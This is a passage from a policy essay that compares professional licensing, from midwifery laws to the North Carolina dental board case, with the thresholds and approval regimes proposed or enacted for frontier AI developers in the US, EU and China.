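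This is good evidence on prices but weaker evidence on quality. Few infants die because of a routine check-up, so infant mortality would barely change if check-ups became modestly worse. Results can differ for harder cases. David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) studied emergency departments run by the federal Veterans Health Administration. They used the number of nurse practitioners on duty when a patient arrived as a source of near-random variation in who treated the patient. Treatment by a nurse practitioner rather than a doctor lengthened the visit by 11 percent and raised preventable hospital admissions within 30 days by 20 percent. But the nurse practitioner did better than the doctor in 38 percent of random pairings. A rule based only on professional title therefore excludes many people who are better at the work than some of those it admits.

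### When licensing saved lives

Early midwifery laws are the best evidence for entry tests in medicine. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began at different times to require midwives to be licensed. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared deaths before and after each law with deaths in places that had not changed their rules. They found that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Maternal death rates of 600 to 700 per 100,000 births were common at the time, so this meant about 42 to 49 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

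These laws differed from most of the restrictions that economists criticise. Many midwives had no formal training, and infection killed many mothers. Basic instruction in hygiene was cheap, but families could not easily tell which midwives had received it. Some leading obstetricians wanted to abolish midwifery, which would have helped their own business, and licensing was the milder policy. The study is therefore strong evidence for a basic standard where none existed, but it provides little evidence on whether to add another year to training that already lasts a decade.

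### The North Carolina dentists

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners had eight members. Practising dentists elected six of them, dental hygienists elected one, and the governor appointed one consumer. Around 2003, non-dentists began to whiten teeth in salons and shopping centres at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm. Eight of the ten dentists who served on the board in the relevant period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

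From 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters telling teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, and warned shopping centres against renting space to them. State law did not define whitening as dentistry, and the board never asked a court or another state body to decide the question. The businesses closed anyway. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust case against the board, which reached the Supreme Court.

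Antitrust law generally does not apply to a state's own policies, and the board argued that as a state agency it shared this immunity. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court ruled against it six to three. When active participants in a market control the board that regulates it, the board has immunity only if the state has clearly adopted the anticompetitive policy and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must not be an active participant in the same market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must be able to veto or change them.

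Justice Alito, dissenting, replied that the board was a state agency regardless of who sat on it, and that states had put practitioners on such boards for more than a century. He also complained that the majority had not defined control. The majority left unclear, for instance, whether three dentists control a board of seven if the other four usually defer to them.

The ruling lets professionals keep running boards but exposes those boards to antitrust suits if nobody outside the profession checks their decisions. Most states that responded added a check without changing who sits on the boards. In 2015, Oklahoma's governor ordered boards to send many of their decisions to the attorney general for review. Georgia made its governor responsible for supervising licensing boards in 2016, and Mississippi created a review commission of three elected state officials in 2017. A reviewer without medical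 or dental knowledge may still find it hard to contradict a board that says a rule is necessary for safety.

The decision also affected medicine. Teladoc, which offers consultations by telephone and video, sued the Texas Medical Board over a rule that would have required a face-to-face examination before many prescriptions. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2015, and Teladoc dropped its suit after the Texas legislature passed a more permissive law in 2017.

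### Separating accreditors from professional associations

In 2026 the federal government tried to weaken the profession's influence at an earlier step, the accreditation of schools. The process began in April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the education secretary to recognise new accreditors and hold existing ones accountable, including by ending their recognition (Nixon Peabody, *Executive order targets higher education accreditors with focus on medical education*, 2025). The order singled out the LCME for its diversity requirements. The next month the LCME dropped its standard on diversity programmes, citing conflicts with state laws.

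The department published its final rule in October 2026, with "no substantive changes" from an August draft, according to Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. The draft, U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), sets these conditions for federal recognition:

- A related professional association may not share staff, equipment or computer systems with the accreditor, review its budget or dues, or give it feedback on its standards. From July 2028 they may not have offices in the same building.
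- An accreditor may not restrict access to a profession, for example by demanding longer training, unless it gives the government clear and convincing evidence that the public needs the restriction, that the benefits exceed the costs and that nothing milder would work.
- A new accreditor no longer needs two years of experience before it applies. It can apply once one school or programme has asked it for accreditation, but must approve one before it wins recognition.

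Most of the rule takes effect in July 2027. The rule would change the LCME considerably, because the AMA and the AAMC have provided its staff and offices. *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* (Blake, 2026) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association has already announced that it will separate from its accreditor. *AMA, AAMC up in arms over new accreditation rule* (Brady, 2026) reported in December that medical groups were preparing to fight the rule in court and were questioning whether the department had the power to impose it.

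New accreditors have been rare. In a February 2026 document, the U.S. Department of Education listed only five recognized since 2001, the latest in 2015. More competition might lower fees and reduce needless paperwork. But schools choose and pay their accreditor, so a weak school has a reason to look for a lenient one. The department says in its draft that it considered this possibility when it loosened the rules in 2019. An accreditor could be captured in this way even if it were independent of the AMA.

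Requiring clear and convincing evidence would stop an accreditor from lengthening training just to protect incomes, but it could also block a useful standard whose benefits nobody has yet measured. The best evidence for licensing midwives, for example, appeared about a century after the first laws requiring it.

The rule removes an association's influence over standards, but accreditors are still not fully independent. It adds federal requirements on matters such as intellectual diversity, which have little to do with whether a graduate can treat patients safely.

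### Why expertise keeps the profession involved

Only people who understand surgery can judge well whether a surgical trainee is competent, and most of them are surgeons. The new federal rule no longer requires accreditors of professional programmes to include practitioners on their decision-making bodies, but it still requires "competent and knowledgeable individuals". For a medical school, many of those will be doctors. The rule also forbids feedback from professional associations, so accreditors lose an easy way to find out that a standard is obsolete or impractical. NAICU's *Washington Update*, published by an association of private colleges, warned that the separation requirements would significantly disrupt some accreditors.

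Expertise justifies giving professions less control over entry than they usually have. Doctors know better than anyone what a safe prescriber has to know, but they have no special knowledge of how much more patients should pay for a small gain in safety, and they have a financial interest in the answer. They often decide both questions at once, since the decision to lengthen residency is a medical judgement that also restricts the supply of doctors. They may also sincerely overvalue the training they went through. AI evaluation raises a similar problem, because many of the people best able to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

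Britain separates these decisions more than the United States does. Doctors once elected most members of the General Medical Council, which registers British doctors and sets standards for their education. Since 2009 half its members have been lay people, and all members are appointed. Doctors still supply the technical judgement, but the government controls the number of medical school places in England and has kept it low for long periods to save money, much as Congress did with residencies in 1997.

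## Which AI developers are covered: thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending

A state medical board can require a licence from everyone who treats patients because treating patients is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell in advance which AI developers might build a dangerous model. American legislators have therefore set coverage thresholds, which are levels of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies to a developer. Developers below every threshold are exempt, so the choice of threshold matters as much as what the rule requires.

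### What the three measures stand for

AI models trained with more arithmetic operations are generally more capable, so legislators use training computation as a stand-in for capability, and capability as a rough guide to danger. Developers can estimate the computation before training begins, whereas nobody can test what a model does until it exists. American laws mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, crossing the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Firm C, which spends $300 million on AI over 36 months, could afford this.

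Revenue is a proxy for a developer's ability to pay for auditors and lawyers. It is a poor guide to danger, because a company can earn billions from a harmless product. It also excludes money from investors, which Firm C depends on. Spending on AI includes that money and measures the scale of a developer's work, although a wasteful developer can outspend a rival without building anything more dangerous.

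### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, uses all three measures. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. In early September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on LegiScan, a bill-tracking site. The tiers below come from the bill's text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

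| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on the risks of using its models internally, normally every three months |
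| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which reports at least every six months; respond to its recommendations |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must meet every duty in the table. A developer's place in the table depends on the total revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. AI spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company records it in its accounts.

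Both the safety framework and the IVO's work concern catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

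The annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements. Only a very large developer would need an IVO, a licensed outsider, to judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough.

Registration is the only duty in the table that a developer must meet before operating. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing that names its main owners. This is still registration, not licensing. Most of the other duties apply to developers already operating, although the government could also stop any frontier developer's model by emergency order.

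### The state laws, the June draft and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for the other states. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) says that one of the choices California has to make as it begins is which companies to include.

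New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

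The change reduced the obligations of developers with substantial investment but few sales. Firm C could well have spent more than $100 million of its $300 million on computing, which would have made it a large developer under the original law but does not under the amended one. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also applies civil penalties for failing to publish or report only to large developers. Firm C would still have to report a serious incident, but that clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. The law also exempts academic research at accredited New York universities, based on who trained the model rather than what it can do.

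In SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois General Assembly copied both of California's thresholds and added an annual outside audit. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and to have a safety framework and an auditor from January 2028.

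The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that even the draft's lowest tier covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A developer with no revenue could therefore have trained the world's most powerful model without any obligations under the draft. The FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue condition from the lowest tier.

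The European Union's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold and does not use revenue to decide who is covered. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. It may contest the classification, and the European Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Codes of practice under the Act must adjust their reporting commitments to a participant's size and capacity, which makes it easier for smaller firms to show compliance. The approach is still close to size-neutral, because a small firm with a dangerous model has the same safety duty as a large one.

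| Law or proposal | Status | Threshold for any frontier duties | Threshold for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | $500m revenue in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 operations | $500m revenue in the previous year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, with duties from 2027 and 2028 | 10^26 operations | $500m revenue in the previous year |
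| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 10^26 operations and $50m revenue | Similar to the state laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | 10^26 operations | $50m revenue and $1bn spending, then $5bn and $10bn |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025 | 10^25 operations | No higher tier |

### Where Firms A, B and C fall

Assume that each of the three invented developers has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

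| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | $40bn and $30bn | $900m and $2bn | $30m and $300m |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Large | Lowest tier only |
| State laws | Large | Depends on last year's revenue | Lowest tier only |
| Great American AI Act draft | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | The same duties, with lighter reporting if it counts as a small firm |

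Firm B's duties under the state laws depend on how fast it is growing. If it earned $300 million in each of the three years, it stays below $500 million and owes only the basic duties. If it earned $100 million, $200 million and then $600 million, it is a large developer. The FRONTIER Act treats both cases the same because its test uses the total over 36 months.

The federal revenue threshold is also further below the states' $500 million than it appears, because $50 million over 36 months is less than $17 million a year. For most developers that spend $1 billion on AI, the spending condition will therefore determine whether they are covered, and revenue will matter only for those that sell almost nothing.

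### Rich laboratories without revenue, and other edge cases

An investor-funded laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI in three years and earned $2 million would have spent five times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the middle tier. But the bill also sets a revenue condition, which the laboratory would fail, so it would need no safety framework, annual audit or registration. This case is realistic because investors have already put billions of dollars into AI companies with little or nothing to sell.

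The gap is widest if the laboratory keeps its model to itself. A developer has to produce the transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and only large developers have to report regularly on the risks of internal use. A laboratory that used a powerful model solely for its own research would have to report to the government if something went seriously wrong, but would have almost no obligations before then. The state laws leave the same gap. The EU's rules mostly concern models that reach the European market, so they probably wouldn't cover this laboratory either.

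A $5 million audit would equal 0.1 percent of what this laboratory has already spent, so the obvious reason for a revenue condition, sparing firms that cannot pay, does not apply here. The condition also gives a laboratory near the revenue threshold a reason to postpone sales, which would be a cheap way to avoid scrutiny while investors are covering its costs.

The opposite happens to a company with huge sales and a small AI project. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in annual revenue that spends $200 million on AI and trains one model above 10^26 operations is a large developer in California, New York and Illinois, but stays in the lowest tier under the federal FRONTIER Act. The federal bill seems more sensible here, since revenue from groceries doesn't make a model more dangerous.

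As worded, the bill also counts spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion, so a developer at $980 million that spends another $25 million on protecting its model moves into the middle tier. That is a small part of its budget, but a safety law should probably not count safety spending against a developer.

The definition of an affiliate may be a larger problem. New York and Illinois include companies that control a developer "directly or indirectly", while the FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the Act could exclude a parent company that owns an AI laboratory directly, along with the parent's revenue. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the states' wording.

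The bill is also unclear about how it treats a firm that modifies another developer's model. Its count of operations includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If Firm C downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $100,000 adapting it, the bill could be read to mean either that Firm C is a frontier developer or that it has not trained a frontier model. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a model it has modified only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation.

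### How many models are above the lines

Public counts of models above a threshold soon go out of date, and they are rough because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It based some of these figures on benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models whose computation was known. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so an outsider could not tell from this whether the model was above the American threshold of 10^26.

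Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model above the 10^26 threshold. The paper's central forecast was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A cautious scenario gave 10 and 61 for those dates, and an aggressive one gave 80 and 528.

These are counts of models, not developers, and one developer may have several. They leave out models that never became public or notable, and they count a model and its later refinements once. If the forecast is roughly right, the lowest tier will soon contain many more developers than the few that people usually mean by "frontier". The government might not have a full list of them, because only large developers register under the FRONTIER Act.

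### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise but not lower the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least once every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation.

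The bill requires the official to choose the thresholds that best include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The official must consider, among other things, improvements in algorithms and hardware, which can justify lowering a threshold as well as raising it.

More models cross a fixed computing threshold each year as chips get cheaper and developers spend more. Epoch AI's central forecast assumed that the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to nearly 10^28 in two years. A new model trained with 10^26 operations would then have used about 1 percent as much computation as the largest model. Many models of that size may be harmless, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

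Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, a developer who needs 2 × 10^26 operations for a model in 2026 would need about 2.2 × 10^25 for an equally capable one in 2028, which is well below the threshold. That is a reason to lower the threshold, unless defences against misuse have improved enough.

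Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators want to monitor the most advanced models, it should rise as those models advance, but if they want to cover any model that could cause a catastrophe, it may have to fall. The FRONTIER Act's stated purpose is to cover models that could cause a catastrophe, yet it only allows the threshold to be raised.

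The restriction prevents an official from extending the law to companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and it lets small developers plan without fear of a sudden change. But it also lets a company lobby the official for less regulation without risking more, so the power to raise thresholds is an opening for corrosive capture. If the official raised the middle tier's spending condition from $1 billion to $3 billion, for example, Firm B would no longer need a safety framework or an auditor.

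States might be unable to cover the developers that these thresholds exclude. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and it targets the three existing state laws. Lowering a threshold would then require another act of Congress.

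Other regimes leave more room to raise or lower their thresholds. California's law provides for regular recommendations on its definitions, and officials must publish annual reports that can recommend changes, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The state legislatures would still have to act on these recommendations. The European Commission can itself raise or lower the EU's threshold.

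### Whether exempting small firms prevents entrenchment

Supporters of thresholds respond to the charge that AI safety rules protect incumbents by arguing that the rules cannot keep out small firms that are exempt from them. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not start-ups.

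The argument is largely right about firms such as Firm C. Most AI start-ups never train a model of this size, and the few that do would have to file only two kinds of report. The tiers put the heaviest costs on the largest developers, the reverse of the fixed-cost problem in drug and device approval. A rule meant only to protect Firm A would be unlikely to take this form.

It is weaker for Firm B. A company that spends $2 billion on AI is a more serious rival to Firm A than one that spends $300 million, but it has to pay for a framework, an audit and registration. The thresholds protect the smallest entrants, while the fixed costs fall hardest on growing firms that have just crossed a threshold.

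The timetable slightly favours early developers. A developer that is already large when the FRONTIER Act passes has a year to publish its framework and hire an auditor. One that becomes large later has 90 days, or the rest of that first year if that is longer. The difference may be small, because later firms can read the published rules, copy existing frameworks and anticipate crossing the threshold. It would matter more if auditors were scarce, as Europe's notified bodies for medical devices have been.

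Established developers also have an advantage because the requirements draw on practices they already follow. The FRONTIER Act requires frameworks to draw on widely accepted industry practices, and New York's law refers to "industry consensus best practices". New York's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. A newcomer is therefore expected to adopt methods that its larger rivals worked out. This can happen without any lobbying, and the methods may be good, but it makes it important for the regulator to accept other ways of reaching the same level of safety.

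None of this has been measured yet, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the heavier duties in the other laws have not begun. Researchers would have to check whether developers slow their growth just below a threshold, sell themselves to larger companies, or stop training their own models after crossing it.

### Dangerous models below the line

Critics of thresholds also make the opposite complaint, that small models can be dangerous and the law ignores them. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

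Developers can build such a model with better algorithms or by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Distillation can give the small model much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations supplies the answers, and a second developer uses 10^25 operations to train a new model on them. If the second developer has never trained a larger model, it is probably not a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill does not count the computation used to train the first model toward the second model's total.

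New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra reports. The 2026 amendments removed that clause and the spending test. Aligning the law with California's made it simpler for companies that operate in both states, but left no provision in these state laws that deals with distillation by name.

Computing-power thresholds also miss some kinds of danger. The American definitions cover only general-purpose models trained on broad data, so a specialised model for designing viruses would fall outside them at any size. Such a model would probably also be small, since Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 operations and found no public ones. A model can also become more capable when its user lets it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

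These examples show that a computing threshold cannot be the only safeguard, but it can still be useful. In comments on a California policy report, LawAI, a legal research institute, called training computation an "excellent initial filter" and recommended combining it with tests of what models can do. A filter spares most developers the cost of those tests, but somebody then has to look for dangerous models below the threshold by other means.

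Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no fixed computing threshold, and also covers systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This definition could cover a distilled model regardless of its size or its developer's revenue. But a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model, and a small developer may not be able to afford the test. Legislators could pay for a cheap screening test or rely on a government laboratory to run one, but either option would give the test's designer considerable influence over which developers are covered.

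## Permission to train or release a model: formal approval and official discretion

No American AI law in force requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Under California's SB 53, a developer that publishes the required documents can put its model on sale the same day. Aircraft makers, by contrast, must get approval for a new design, as must companies that offer chatbots to the public in China. But in June 2026, American officials kept two companies' models off the open market for a few weeks without publishing a test that either company could try to pass.

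### How a new aircraft design wins approval

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, its maker needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. In the United States the FAA issues one after four main steps:

1. The FAA and the maker agree on the certification basis, a list of the safety requirements the design must meet. Most come from published regulations. If the design has a feature that the regulations did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
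2. The maker writes certification plans that say how it will prove each requirement, whether by flight test, laboratory test, calculation or inspection.
3. The maker carries out the plans and submits the results, which is called showing compliance.
4. The FAA checks the results against each requirement. When every item on the list has passed, it issues the certificate.

A company that has never built an aircraft can read most of the requirements years before it applies, but the FAA says certifying a new design still typically takes five to nine years. Established makers can get approval more quickly by amending an old certificate, which mainly requires them to prove that the changes are safe. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

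### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make many of the checks on its behalf. Inquiries looked closely at this delegation after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

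The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An FAA office of about 45 staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegated unit. A 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated by mistake. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

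A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was sound in general and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Both findings can be right, because delegation can work well for familiar parts, where the regulator knows what a good result looks like, and still fail on a new feature that the regulator barely understands. An AI regulator would face this problem more often, since so much of what it examined would be new. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each authorised employee individually and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work.

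Large manufacturers are better placed to hold this authority. The FAA requires a company to have enough qualified staff and facilities, and experience with the agency's procedures, which a first-time applicant usually lacks. Smaller firms can hire independent FAA-authorised engineers, but otherwise they wait for the agency.

Suppose an AI regulator had to check 200 requirements for each model and its own staff could clear 20 a month. If Firm A's authorised employees cleared 180 of them, the regulator could finish the rest in a month, but the review would be less independent than one done entirely by the regulator. Firm C, relying on the regulator's staff for all 200, would wait ten months and spend about $83 million in that time, more than a quarter of its three-year AI budget.

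### Applying the aircraft process to AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how a regulator could adapt type certification to frontier models. The process would apply to any model whose planned training would exceed a high threshold of computing power.

| Stage | What the developer and regulator would do |
|---|---|
| Before training | The developer describes the model, its training timetable and the abilities it expects. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then grants a training authorisation |
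| During training | The regulator monitors progress and lists the requirements for legal release. The developer plans experiments to meet each one |
| After training | The developer performs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results |
| Release | The regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions of legal use and the safety measures that must continue |

Aviation has no equivalent of the training authorisation, and a company may design an aircraft without permission because the design alone endangers nobody. A trained model, however, can do harm before anyone sells it, since thieves may copy it or the developer may use it internally. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends regulating from early development onwards. But a developer would then need permission before it had a model to test, so the regulator would have to rely more on the developer's plans and reputation.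 Carpenter's work on drug approval suggests that a newcomer would do worse under those conditions, even if its model were as safe as an incumbent's.

The requirements are a bigger difficulty. Aircraft makers know most of theirs in advance, but under this proposal the regulator would write the list after training had begun, so Firm C would have to commit its money before it knew what it had to prove about the finished model. The earliest applicants would also help work out the tests that later ones face, much as the pioneers did in Stern's study of medical devices. *Certified Safe* accepts that specifying demonstrable requirements and designing reliable experiments for them are major unsolved problems. Its urgent recommendations include better evaluation techniques and an early start on defining when a model is ready for release.

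The proposal supports its choice of aviation by noting that American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in aircraft whose design the FAA had approved. It is also out of date. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though the airliner's design did not cause it.

### Earlier proposals for licences and compulsory tests

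*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that governments might license the release of frontier models and potentially their development. Licensing was one of several options, which also included a supervisory authority that could punish developers for breaking safety standards. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper says they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper also warned against overregulation and conceded that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

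In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a Department of Energy programme to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They could not release a covered model without complying. But the bill set no pass mark, so a developer that complied could release a model that had tested badly. The department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules.

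The bill's coverage does not depend on a developer's revenue or age, so it is close to size-neutral, but its penalties are harder on small firms. At the minimum fine of $1 million a day, Firm C's 36-month revenue would be used up in 30 days, while Firm A's would last about 110 years.

### China's filing requirement

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Although the process is called a filing, the authorities can refuse it. A provincial office examines the application first, and the national office then reviews it. The rules exempt research and internal use that never reaches the Chinese public.

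Applicants assess themselves against an official standard, and the authorities can run their own tests. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96 percent acceptable. Applicants also prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Political control is a large part of the purpose of these requirements. Most of them concern what a model says, so passing is poor evidence that a model could not help with a cyberattack.

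The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. Products that only call on a model that has already passed the full filing need a simpler registration with a provincial office, and 306 had completed it by the same month. This spares small firms most of the cost but leaves them dependent on a company that has completed the full filing.

Little is known about how the burden varies with firm size. The published lists include only the services that passed, not those that the authorities refused or their makers withdrew, and they omit how long each review took. The first approvals in August 2023 included the start-ups Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax along with Baidu and ByteDance, while the much larger Alibaba was not approved until September. Those start-ups had ample funding, so their success is weak evidence about poorer firms. The testing itself should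 be affordable, because one person checking 200 items a day could review the 4,000 in 20 working days, but an unpredictable wait could cost a small firm much more.

### American release decisions in 2026

The United States adopted its own form of prior review without passing a law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

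Under Trump's AI executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. This limit applies only to that section, so the government remained free to use its powers under other laws.

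Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two versions of one Anthropic model, both released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners. The department's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could use either version, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not verify their nationality in real time.

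On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not address Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. The department withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

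Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. People briefed at the meetings told Axios that it covers only closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that developers' own employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review.

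On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company had split its June release the same way before the government intervened, so the restriction on Mythos 5.1 is not by itself evidence of official pressure. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had been allowed to see it.

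### Whether this amounts to licensing

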